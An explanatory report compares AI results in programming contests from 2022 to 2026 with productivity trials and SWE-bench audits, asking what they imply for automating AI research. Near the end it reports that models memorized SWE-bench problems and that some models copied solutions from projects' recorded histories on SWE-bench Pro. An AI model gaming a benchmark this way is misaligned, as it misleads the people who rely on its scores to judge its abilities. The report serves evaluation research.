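# Competitive programming ratings and real-world software productivity: what the gap says about automating AI research

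## What contest ratings and productivity studies measure

Contest ratings and productivity studies both measure how well AI systems write software, but their results have been very different. In 2026 an OpenAI system came first in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, one of the most prestigious programming contests, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools.

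Part of the gap comes from timing, since the developers used tools from the first half of 2025. But the two results would be hard to compare even if the dates matched, because contest ratings are based on who finished ahead of whom, while the productivity study measured how many hours the work took.

### How a programming contest works

Contestants get a written problem statement, a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, and a fixed number of hours. A typical problem might ask for a program that finds the shortest route between two junctions on a road map with up to 200,000 junctions and finishes within two seconds. The contestant uploads the program to an automatic judge, which is software that runs it on hidden tests and returns a verdict. The samples mainly illustrate the problem and the input format, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Elo Lies*, so a program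 can pass all of them and still fail on an extreme case. The judge does not assess whether another person could read the program or change it later.

In an algorithmic contest each problem has an exact answer, and a program passes or fails. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) ranked contestants by their total points on five problems, to which the organisers assigned 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Ties went to the contestant with the lower penalty, which was the time taken plus five minutes for every wrong attempt. Someone who solved only one of the hardest problems would therefore beat someone who solved only the two easiest.

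A heuristic contest sets an optimisation problem with no known best answer. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI systems built from past AtCoder contests, describes one about deliveries. Given a large collection of pickup and drop-off points on a grid, the program has at most two seconds of computing time to choose a set number of orders and plan a tour that starts and ends at the depot and visits each pickup before its drop-off. Shorter tours score better. Contestants keep submitting improved versions for about four hours in short contests, or one to two weeks in long ones. The scoreboard shown during the 2026 finals was provisional. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the judge then ran each final submission on fresh inputs, so contestants had little to gain from tuning a program to the scoreboard.

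Four names recur in work on AI and contests:

- Codeforces is a website that hosts live algorithmic contests, and most of the ratings that AI companies quote are on its scale.
- AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs contests of both types.
- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In 2024 it gave them ten hours for six problems, with up to 50 submissions on each, the conditions that OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists for the company's own entry.
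- The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams, three students to a team and one computer between them.

### The rating formula

Chess had an answer long ago to the problem of comparing players who have never met. Arpad Elo developed his rating system in 1959, as Batty (2019), in *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, recounts, and programming contests borrowed it. If contestant A has the rating Ra and contestant B has the rating Rb, then the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

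1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, (Rb − Ra)/400 is −1, ten to the power of −1 is 0.1, and the chance is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 800 points gives about 99%, because every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 400 is a convention. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace it to the United States Chess Federation, which already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player. Elo scaled his formula so that a 200-point lead would mean a chance of roughly 75%.

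The chess rating formula has to be adapted for programming contests, which may rank thousands of contestants at once instead of pairing two players. For any guess at a contestant's rating, the formula gives each rival's chance of finishing ahead, and the sum of those chances is the expected number of rivals ahead. If the guess is 1,800 and the rivals are rated 1,400, 1,800 and 2,200, their chances are 9%, 50% and 91%, so 1.5 rivals are expected to finish ahead. If all three did, the guess was too high, and the software tries lower ones until the expected and actual placings agree. Zheng and colleagues rate AI models this way. Codeforces itself adds what *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes as ad hoc adjustments, to separate the top players and limit rating inflation.

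Problems have ratings too. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains that when a contestant and a problem have the same rating, the contestant has an even chance of solving the problem during the contest. Researchers can therefore estimate an AI system's rating from the problems it solves, without entering it in a live contest.

A contest rating ranks someone against other people who enter programming contests. It has no unit, so a rating of 2,800 does not mean twice as much skill as 1,400. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, and Codeforces could add 1,000 points to everybody without changing any prediction. According to figures in *CodeElo* (2025), a rating of about 1,090 put a Codeforces user halfway up the field in November 2024, and about 1,600 put them ahead of 90% of users. A rating of 2,400 is in the top 1%, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation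 on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026). Climbing from 1,600 to 2,400 therefore takes someone past roughly a tenth of the field. The ratings don't measure how much more working software that person could produce in a week, or whether anybody would want it.

Heuristic contests come a little closer to measuring useful output. A haulage firm would pay to shorten its delivery routes, and Imajuku and colleagues argue that these tasks mirror real problems in industry. But the ranking discards most of the information about route length, since the winner gets the same first place whether their route is 10% shorter than the runner-up's or only slightly shorter.

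AtCoder also designed its heuristic rating never to fall after a bad contest, so it rewards a contestant's best results. This is why OpenAI's o3 model, a leading system in early 2025, could rate above the human average on the *ALE-Bench* problems (1,456 against 1,414) even though its average performance on them was below the human average (1,044 against 1,260).

Ratings of AI systems are noisy as well. DeepSeek's R1 model was first reported with a Codeforces rating of 2,029, but a later report gave the same version 1,530. Under the rating formula, a contestant with the first rating should finish ahead of one with the second about 95% of the time. Zheng and colleagues looked for causes using five models and 37 past contests. Changing the order of failed and successful submissions moved a rating by up to 394 points, because failed attempts before a success carry a penalty. The choice of contest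 division changed one model's rating by 1,122 points.

Evaluators also have to decide how to account for time, since faster solvers place higher and a machine can work on every problem at once. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI gave its model the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. That is reasonable, but another laboratory could choose differently, so a gap of a few hundred points between two AI systems in different reports may come from the set-up alone. The set-up is much less likely to explain a jump from the middle of the field to first place in a live final.

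### What productivity studies count

Studies of working developers measure uplift, which is how much more a person or team achieves with AI than without it. The result depends on what counts as achievement, and researchers have used several measures.

The most direct measure of productivity is time per task. Becker and colleagues divide the average completion time with AI allowed by the average time with AI forbidden, and subtract one. −50% means tasks took half as long, and +19% means they took 19% longer. The same effect gives a different percentage when measured as output instead of time, which causes some confusion when people compare studies. Halving the time doubles the number of tasks a developer can finish in a day, while a 19% increase in time cuts that number by about 16%.

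Timing people is laborious, so many studies instead count items in developers' records, such as lines of code and pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which other developers review before it is merged. These counts are easy to collect for thousands of people. However, Becker and colleagues warn that they can rise even when productivity doesn't, because AI may write wordier code that does the same job, or a developer may split one change into several smaller pull requests.

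Releases, the versions of a program that go out to users, are harder to inflate in this way, though one release may contain a year's work and the next only a corrected typo. Most people care more about the software's value to its users, which nobody can measure directly and which doesn't always rise with development speed. When METR (2026), the research organisation behind the 2025 trial, ran a follow-up with newer tools, some developers reported that AI had changed which kinds of task they took on, so hours saved were no longer a good measure of value gained.

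Whatever a study measures, it has to separate the effect of AI from other differences between people who use it and people who don't. Keen users may already be better programmers, or may work on newer and simpler projects. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the AI tool to people or tasks at random. In the 2025 trial, developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one, so hard and easy tasks had the same chance of being assigned to AI.

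One side can still get harder tasks by chance, especially when there are few tasks. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual standard is 95%, which means that if they ran the same study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the 19% slowdown, METR gives an interval from +2% to +39%. The data therefore fit poorly with any average speedup for those developers on those tasks, but the slowdown could have been trivial or serious. Among the developers who were new to the follow-up, the estimate was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. That range includes zero, so the result does not settle whether AI helped them.

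A confidence interval accounts for little besides chance, so it does not correct for selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. METR's follow-up had this problem. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

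Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25 hours out of 100, or 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the study covers only seven tasks, on which AI saves ten hours out of 70, or about 14%. This estimate is far too low even if the coin flip is fair, because the coin flip only assigns the tasks the developer submits. METR concluded that its new figures were probably a lower bound on the true benefit.

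Contests have their own selection effect, in the opposite direction. A problem gets into a contest only if the organisers can state it completely in about a page and write a program to grade the answers. OpenAI's researchers give this as a reason for testing models on contest problems, which they call "objectively gradable". Ordinary software work isn't selected this way, and much of it consists of finding out what somebody wants.

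### Why the comparison matters for AI research

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments. If AI speeds up that work, the better systems that result could speed up the next round of research. The speed of this feedback loop depends on how much each generation of AI helps researchers, and one way to guess is to look at fields where people already use AI. METR calls the productivity of developers "an important input to AI R&D acceleration" for this reason. In programming contests, AI went from an average contestant to first place in about four years. In the 2025 trial, AI with impressive test scores did not speed up developers' work. Which precedent is the better guide depends on how much of AI research a program can score, and how much resembles the tasks in that trial, where developers worked in huge old codebases and had to satisfy a reviewer.

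## AI results in programming contests, 2022 to 2026

Most early contest results for AI systems are ratings that developers calculated by running their systems on old contests, while most later results come from live contests with human competitors.

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to match an average contestant. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, ran it on ten recent Codeforces contests with more than 5,000 entrants each, and on average it placed in the top 54.3%. They estimated its rating at 1,238, higher than 72% of recently active users. They suggest the two rankings differ because strong competitors enter contests more often than weak ones. An AI system's percentile therefore depends on which people the developer compares it with.

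The next few ratings in the table come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. GPT-4o was a chat model that answered without reasoning at length first, while the later models o1 and o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI prepared o1-ioi, a version of o1, for IOI 2024, the olympiad for school students. The main accounts of OpenAI's contest entries in 2025 and 2026 are The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) and the article by Understanding AI.

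Other developers were winning too. Aliyeva (2026) reported in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, had won with a system that ran on models from OpenAI and Google. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim in *GrandCode* that their own system took first place in three live Codeforces rounds. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe running an NVIDIA system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest.

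| Date | System | Contest | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AlphaCode (DeepMind) | Ten past Codeforces contests | Rating 1,238 | Developer's simulation |
| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 (Google DeepMind) | Codeforces | 85th percentile | Developer's estimate |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Past Codeforces contests | Rating 808 | Developer's simulation |
| 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Past Codeforces contests | Rating 1,673 | Developer's simulation |
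| 2024 | o1-ioi (OpenAI) | Past Codeforces contests | Rating 2,214 | Developer's simulation |
| 2024 | o1-ioi (OpenAI) | IOI 2024 | 213 points out of 600, 49th percentile | Live, 50 submissions per problem |
| Early 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Past Codeforces contests | Rating 2,724 | Developer's simulation |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI model | AtCoder heuristic final | Second | Live, ten hours |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI system | IOI 2025 | Behind five of 330 humans | OpenAI's account of its rank |
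| September 2025 | OpenAI models | ICPC 2025 | 12 problems out of 12 | Five hours, no internet access |
| December 2025 | ALE-Agent (Sakana AI) | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | First, ahead of 804 people | Live, four hours, about $1,300 |
| March 2026 | GrandCode (DeepReinforce) | Three Codeforces rounds | First in all three | Live, developers' claim |
| July 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder heuristic final | First | Live exhibition, two days |
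| July 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder algorithmic final | First, 8,300 points to 4,300 | Live exhibition, no internet access |
| August 2026 | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (NVIDIA) | IOI 2026 | 535.4 points out of 600, top human 498.27 | During the contest, but unofficial and unsupervised |

The ICPC, the university contest, has no 2026 result. Its front page lists the "2026" finals in Dubai for 4–9 April 2027, but another ICPC page lists them for 15–20 November 2026.

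### Many attempts, few submissions

A language model rarely writes the same program twice, so a developer can have it make thousands of attempts at one problem. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being correct, then the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 1% chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000, and is almost certain to solve it within 10,000. Test-time compute is the computation spent on repeated attempts like these, or on longer reasoning before each answer.

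The hard part is then to pick out the correct program, because contests limit submissions or penalise wrong ones. AlphaCode did it in three steps:

1. It generated a huge number of programs for each problem, up to a million according to OpenAI's researchers. AlphaCode had learned from 715 GB of public code and then from a collection of contest problems with solutions.
2. It ran every program on the sample tests in the problem statement and threw away those that failed.
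3. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved, since programs that behave alike are often versions of the same idea. It then chose a small set to submit, with a limit of ten per problem.

With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of problems that were not in its training data. Earlier systems had solved about 1–5% of the problems in older collections.

### Training on verifiable rewards

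Sampling improves a model's results without improving the model itself. To improve the model, developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted to favor the kinds of attempts that earn rewards. Contest problems suit this method because they offer a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute, in this case by checking whether the code passes the tests.

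In NVIDIA's recipe, which is typical, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems in every training step. Software compiled and ran each program, then scored it 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. If four of the 16 attempts at a problem pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and a failing one is 0.25 below it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the text of the passing attempts becomes more likely and the text of the failing attempts less likely. Nobody has to write a reference solution or grade the reasoning.

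If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 pass, there is no difference to learn from, so the model learns mostly from problems it solves only some of the time. Each attempt may run to 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but receives a single reward, which doesn't directly show which steps in the reasoning were useful.

OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for the jump from GPT-4o's rating of 808 to o1's 1,673. Further reinforcement learning aimed at coding brought o1-ioi to 1,807, before OpenAI applied any special method for choosing submissions.

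Ficek and colleagues measured the effects of different kinds of training separately. Their smaller model initially scored 130 points on the IOI 2025 problems with one attempt at each. Training it on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model raised that to 280, and reinforcement learning then added only 11 points. The smaller model had already gained much of its skill from the stronger model's solutions, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning matters little in general. NVIDIA's larger model had no additional reinforcement learning on contest problems, but it started from a version that had already been trained on verifiable rewards.

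### From hand-built selection to general training

For IOI 2024, OpenAI's engineers designed an elaborate way to choose o1-ioi's submissions. Olympiad problems consist of subtasks, easier or more restricted versions that earn part of the 100 points, and a contestant keeps their best score on each. The procedure had five steps:

1. The engineers prepared a separate version of the problem for each subtask, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each version.
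2. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. This produced 256 test inputs per subtask.
3. Software ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped together all those that gave identical outputs.
4. A learned scoring function rated the programs, with deductions for errors on the model's own tests and for failures on the public ones. The engineers had tuned the size of the deductions on earlier olympiads.
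5. The system submitted up to 50 programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

The selection procedure earned 213 points, nearly 60 more than the 156 that fifty random choices would have earned on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model had therefore already written good enough programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure had missed many of them.

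OpenAI then tried o3 on the same six problems with a much simpler procedure. For each one, the engineers gave o3 the whole problem, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, which kept to the usual limit of 50 submissions. o3 scored 395.64. Through further reinforcement learning, it had learned to do some of the checking that the engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program alongside its fast one and compared their answers.

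Selection still mattered, though. For o3's Codeforces rating, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. On one problem rated 2,300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random submissions would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct one, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. The rating of 2,724 therefore reflects both o3 and this selection process, and a single program from o3 would likely do worse.

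### Using the judge's feedback

AlphaCode and o1-ioi generated all their candidates before submitting anything. NVIDIA's system, GenCorrect, instead works in rounds and uses the results of one round to guide the next. This is how a round works on an IOI problem:

1. The model generates up to 200 programs, and software discards any that do not compile.
2. GenCorrect groups similar programs and picks ten that differ from one another.
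3. It submits those ten, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. It records the best score so far on each subtask. The model receives these scores in the next round, along with three earlier programs, chosen to preserve the subtasks it has solved, fill the remaining gaps and keep some variety.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50. On IOI 2025, the larger NVIDIA model averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502 after five. It gained much less on the ICPC 2025 problems, where it went from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the judges' feedback. ICPC feedback shows only whether a program passed everything, while IOI feedback shows which parts of the problem still need work.

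For the live run in 2026, NVIDIA expanded the last round to 1,000 programs. The model wrote its own test inputs and a scoring script, and software used them to choose the final ten submissions. GrandCode goes further by continuing reinforcement learning while it works on a problem, according to its developers. It also divides the work among modules that propose ideas, write solutions and generate tests.

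### Simulated ratings and live results

OpenAI's researchers designed their own Codeforces simulations and tried to make them realistic, using the full set of tests and checking their grading against the official service. But they allowed the models ten submissions per problem against the complete tests, which raises the estimated rating, because human contestants see only preliminary test results during a contest. They also used human solving times for the models, which OpenAI says lowered o3's rating, because o3 would have been faster on a large cluster.

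The results of o1-ioi show that a simulated rating can be a poor predictor of performance in a particular live contest. Its simulated rating of 2,214 put it ahead of 98% of Codeforces users, but it finished in the 49th percentile at IOI 2024. Most of that difference is probably due to stronger opponents, since olympiad contestants have to earn a place on a national team, while anyone can join Codeforces. Even so, a reader who knew only the simulated percentile would have expected a medal. The IOI result is also better documented, because a member of the olympiad's technical committee hosted the portal through which o1-ioi submitted its programs.

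The Codeforces rating of 3,471 quoted for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also calls for caution because it is unverified. If it were right, the rating formula would give the model about a 99% chance of finishing ahead of o3. The model scored 40.28% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), an independent test on the olympiad problems of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Humans needed at least 60% for a gold medal in each of those years.

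The two numbers do not strictly contradict each other. Vals AI lets a model write and run its own tests but never tells it how a submission scored, while a Codeforces simulation can allow several tries. Independent testers can also get different results. NVIDIA's researchers measured DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an earlier related model, at 55.3% on the 2025 problems, while Vals AI measured a version of it at 32.72% across three years. The versions, years and set-ups all differ, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

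Live contests remove much of this guesswork, but the evidence for their results also varies in quality. The evidence for GrandCode's three victories is its developers' report. NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026 followed the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access, but nobody from the olympiad supervised it, and the score is not in the official rankings. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms the winning human score in that comparison, 498.27 by Xu Qiwen of China.

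NVIDIA's margin over Xu was also modest. After the contest, the researchers ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The worst run would have finished just behind him. The system was clearly at the level of the best contestant, but a single run does not show that it would beat him every time.

### Submission limits, penalties and compute

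A person might write a few serious solutions to a problem in five hours, so 50 submissions are plenty, but a machine can use all 50 to try different ideas. Because the IOI doesn't penalise wrong submissions, it favours systems like GenCorrect, which uses each submission partly to gather information.

Other contests penalize wrong attempts more heavily. AlphaCode's main test used a limit of ten submissions as a stand-in for penalties, so a success on the tenth try counted as much as one on the first. ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's total time for each wrong attempt at a problem it eventually solves. At ICPC 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. If the ninth was the correct one, the eight failures would have added 160 minutes.

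That penalty could not have changed the ranking, because teams rank by problems solved and time only breaks ties. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, with ten wrong attempts of its own on them (ICPC, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved (Ticong, 2025). OpenAI said its system worked under the same conditions as the students (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the company's models could run their code but had no internet access.

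Compute is a more serious objection. NVIDIA used up to 760 high-end processors during IOI 2026. The system could generate 200 programs per problem in each of four rounds and 1,000 in the last, for a total of 1,800 per problem and 10,800 for the contest. If these programs were about as long as the model's answers to the 2025 problems, they would total roughly 900 million tokens. Ficek and colleagues say that the contest did not compare the system with humans on equal resources.

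Results can be far worse when a model gets little compute. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, a much newer model than o1-ioi, at medium reasoning effort with one attempt per answer. The model scored below the average contestant on all but one of the study's olympiad tasks. On the 2024 task Message, it earned less than half of the gold medallists' average, so less than 50 points out of 100. o1-ioi scored 79.64 on the same task when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions.

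This objection is weaker for the newest models, which no longer need hundreds of processors and 50 submissions to reach top olympiad scores, at least on problems that are already public. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had full marks on all 18 problems in Vals AI's test. Each worked inside a coding agent, software that lets a model edit files and run commands, and neither got feedback from the judge. Astra took about 32 minutes and cost $6.50 per problem, and Argon took about 24 minutes and cost $5.31.

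### Old problems in the training data

A model's training data may include a published problem or its solution. Developers call this contamination, and it can make recall look like problem-solving. They usually guard against it by testing on contests held after the training data ends. OpenAI did this for its Codeforces ratings and also searched the training data for similar problems.

NVIDIA removed the IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025 problems from the data it added, but its starting models and the teacher model came out after both contests and may already have learned from those problems. The company also used IOI 2025 to choose settings for its 2026 system. Its 2026 score is stronger evidence because the system finished before the 2026 problems became public.

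Vals AI's figures allow a check for contamination across many models. The average score was 60.78% on the 2024 problems, 56.39% on 2025 and 52.88% on 2026, and 23 of 40 models did worst on the newest set. The gold-medal thresholds suggest that the decline isn't due to harder problems, though they also depend on how strong the contestants were each year. Gold required about 360 points in 2024, 438 in 2025 and 361 in 2026, so the 2025 problems were probably the easiest for humans, and the 2026 set was about as hard as the 2024 one. If difficulty alone explained the scores, the models should have done best in 2025 and about equally well in the other two years.

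Familiarity with the older problems would fit this pattern better. GPT-5.5's scores in the prompt-style study also fell from the 2022 task to the 2024 and 2025 ones, while the average contestant's score barely changed, though the study covered only a handful of tasks. Recent problems may still have become harder specifically for machines. An average drop of eight percentage points is too small to explain the rise from AlphaCode to the current leaders. Astra also scored 100% on the 2026 problems, and Vals AI says the contest took place after Astra's training data ended.

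### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

Few of these objections apply to OpenAI's two wins at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The problems were new, the contest was live and the 12 human finalists in the algorithmic division were among the best in the world. The organisers publicly recognised the results with two "humanity surrenders" awards.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithmic final. The runner-up scored 4,300 points, which corresponds to solving the two easiest problems and one of the two hardest. No human solved the other two. Penalties for wrong attempts only break ties, so they could not have changed the result.

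OpenAI sponsored the event, but the system probably did not have access to the problems in advance, because it struggled with two of them. It solved three problems within an hour, then failed repeatedly on the others. It took about three hours to solve the fourth and longer for the last. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that these two were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before.

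OpenAI's win shows that it could produce better solutions than the finalists in the time available, but The Decoder's report gives no figure for how much compute the system used. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software to scale up test-time compute. OpenAI's models improved quickly. They had not been good enough to enter the algorithmic division in 2025, and Minaiev said that six months before the 2026 final they could not have solved most of its problems.

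The organisers of the heuristic final had chosen a problem they expected to favour humans. Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten OpenAI's model to win the 2025 final, said the new system "completely demolished" its human opponents. He told Understanding AI that humans would probably have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is one of the few attempts to express a contest result in working time, though the task had a complete problem statement and automatic scoring.

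## Tests built from real software projects

Contests leave out much of what software developers do, so researchers have also built tests for AI systems from the records of real software projects. The AI works alone in these tests, so they show how well its abilities carry over to real projects before anyone has to use its code.

### How software tasks differ from contest problems

A contest problem gives contestants everything they need, including the largest possible input, but someone who reports a fault in real software usually describes only one case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example in which a user of pylint, a program that checks Python code, complained that its diagrams ignored type information. The user gave one snippet of code and the output they wanted. Whoever took on the request had to decide what the diagrams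 should show in every other case.

Contestants also learn within moments whether their program is right. A developer can run a project's tests, but those cover only the cases earlier developers thought of. A reviewer may take days to respond, and some bugs are found only when users run into them months later.

A contest program starts as an empty file, and nobody needs it after the contest. Most professional work changes existing codebases, which are often enormous. One project in METR's *Research Update* (2025), a JavaScript library called stdlib-js, has eight million lines. A change has to work with the rest of the code and should reuse what is already there.

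Most contests end within hours, but a large feature can take a team weeks or months, and a poor decision in the first week may not cause trouble until the final week.

Finally, a contest program doesn't have to be readable. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, have to read and change the code later, so they often reject changes that work. They expect a certain style, documentation, new tests and a design that later developers can extend. Some projects write these standards down, but contributors learn many of them only from reviewers' comments.

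### One bug fix from report to merge

Django is a large, widely used framework for building websites in Python. Its rule for valid usernames once accepted a name that ended in a line break. The rule marked the end of the name with a dollar sign, which in Python also matches the position just before a final line break. The person who reported the bug suggested a symbol that matches only at the very end, and the fix made that change in two places.

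Even a fix this small involves more than the substitution. The table follows such a change through the usual steps.

| Step | Could an automatic judge score it? |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the behaviour is a bug and worth fixing | No |
| Find the code responsible | Only indirectly, if the finished fix works |
| Change the rule | Yes, by trying a username that ends in a line break |
| Check that ordinary usernames and other features still work | Yes, as far as the existing tests reach |
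| Write a new test so that the bug does not return | Partly: software can confirm that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new |
| Follow the project's style and update its documentation | Partly: software can check formatting, but not whether an explanation is clear |
| Answer reviewers' questions and revise the change | No |
| Decide to merge | No |

The steps that a judge cannot score might take a few minutes for the username bug. They take much longer when a change affects how other people use the software, because the maintainers have to agree on the new behaviour.

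### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, automates the steps that a judge can score. Its creators collected resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the pull request that settled each one. A test then runs as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. It writes a change to the code without seeing the tests.
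3. Software applies the change and runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check whether the model solved the problem.
4. Software also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix. These check whether the model broke anything else.

The model gets credit only if every test passes. The task is more realistic than a contest problem, because the model has to navigate a large codebase and work from a report written for other people, but the scoring is the same as in an algorithmic contest.

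Some of the original problems were vague or had unreliable tests, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them. Three engineers checked each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of progress. The best models completed 40–52% of the problems in early 2025 and 70–75% by August. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench

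Scores had risen only six points in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. The pylint request was one of these. Its tests depended on a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a model could fix the diagrams perfectly and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, had resolved three separate reports, but the model received only one of them and had to pass the tests for all three.

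The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated for the whole benchmark. If those 82 problems could not be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

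Some models had memorized details of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned an option introduced in a later version of Django. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the report and the fix for the username bug when given only the bug's ID.

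The flawed tests lowered scores and the leaked solutions raised them, and nobody can separate the two effects. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement after five months. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the new benchmark. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

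Some of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro helped the models. The engineers found that 9.4% of tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. If 30% of tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 10% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

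OpenAI traces many of these problems to the way developers work. Developers write bug reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular change, so neither was meant to serve as an exam. Contest organisers avoid this difficulty by writing the statement and the tests together, for people who have never seen the contest question.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

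Even with perfect tests, a high score would show only that the code works. METR has run two studies of whether projects could use such code.

The August 2025 study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, on 18 tasks from stdlib-js and hypothesis, a Python testing library. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model worked alone, and its code passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests in full and judged that none was ready to merge.

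Four of those 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke rules on formatting or types, and two were hard to read or maintain. One had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed.

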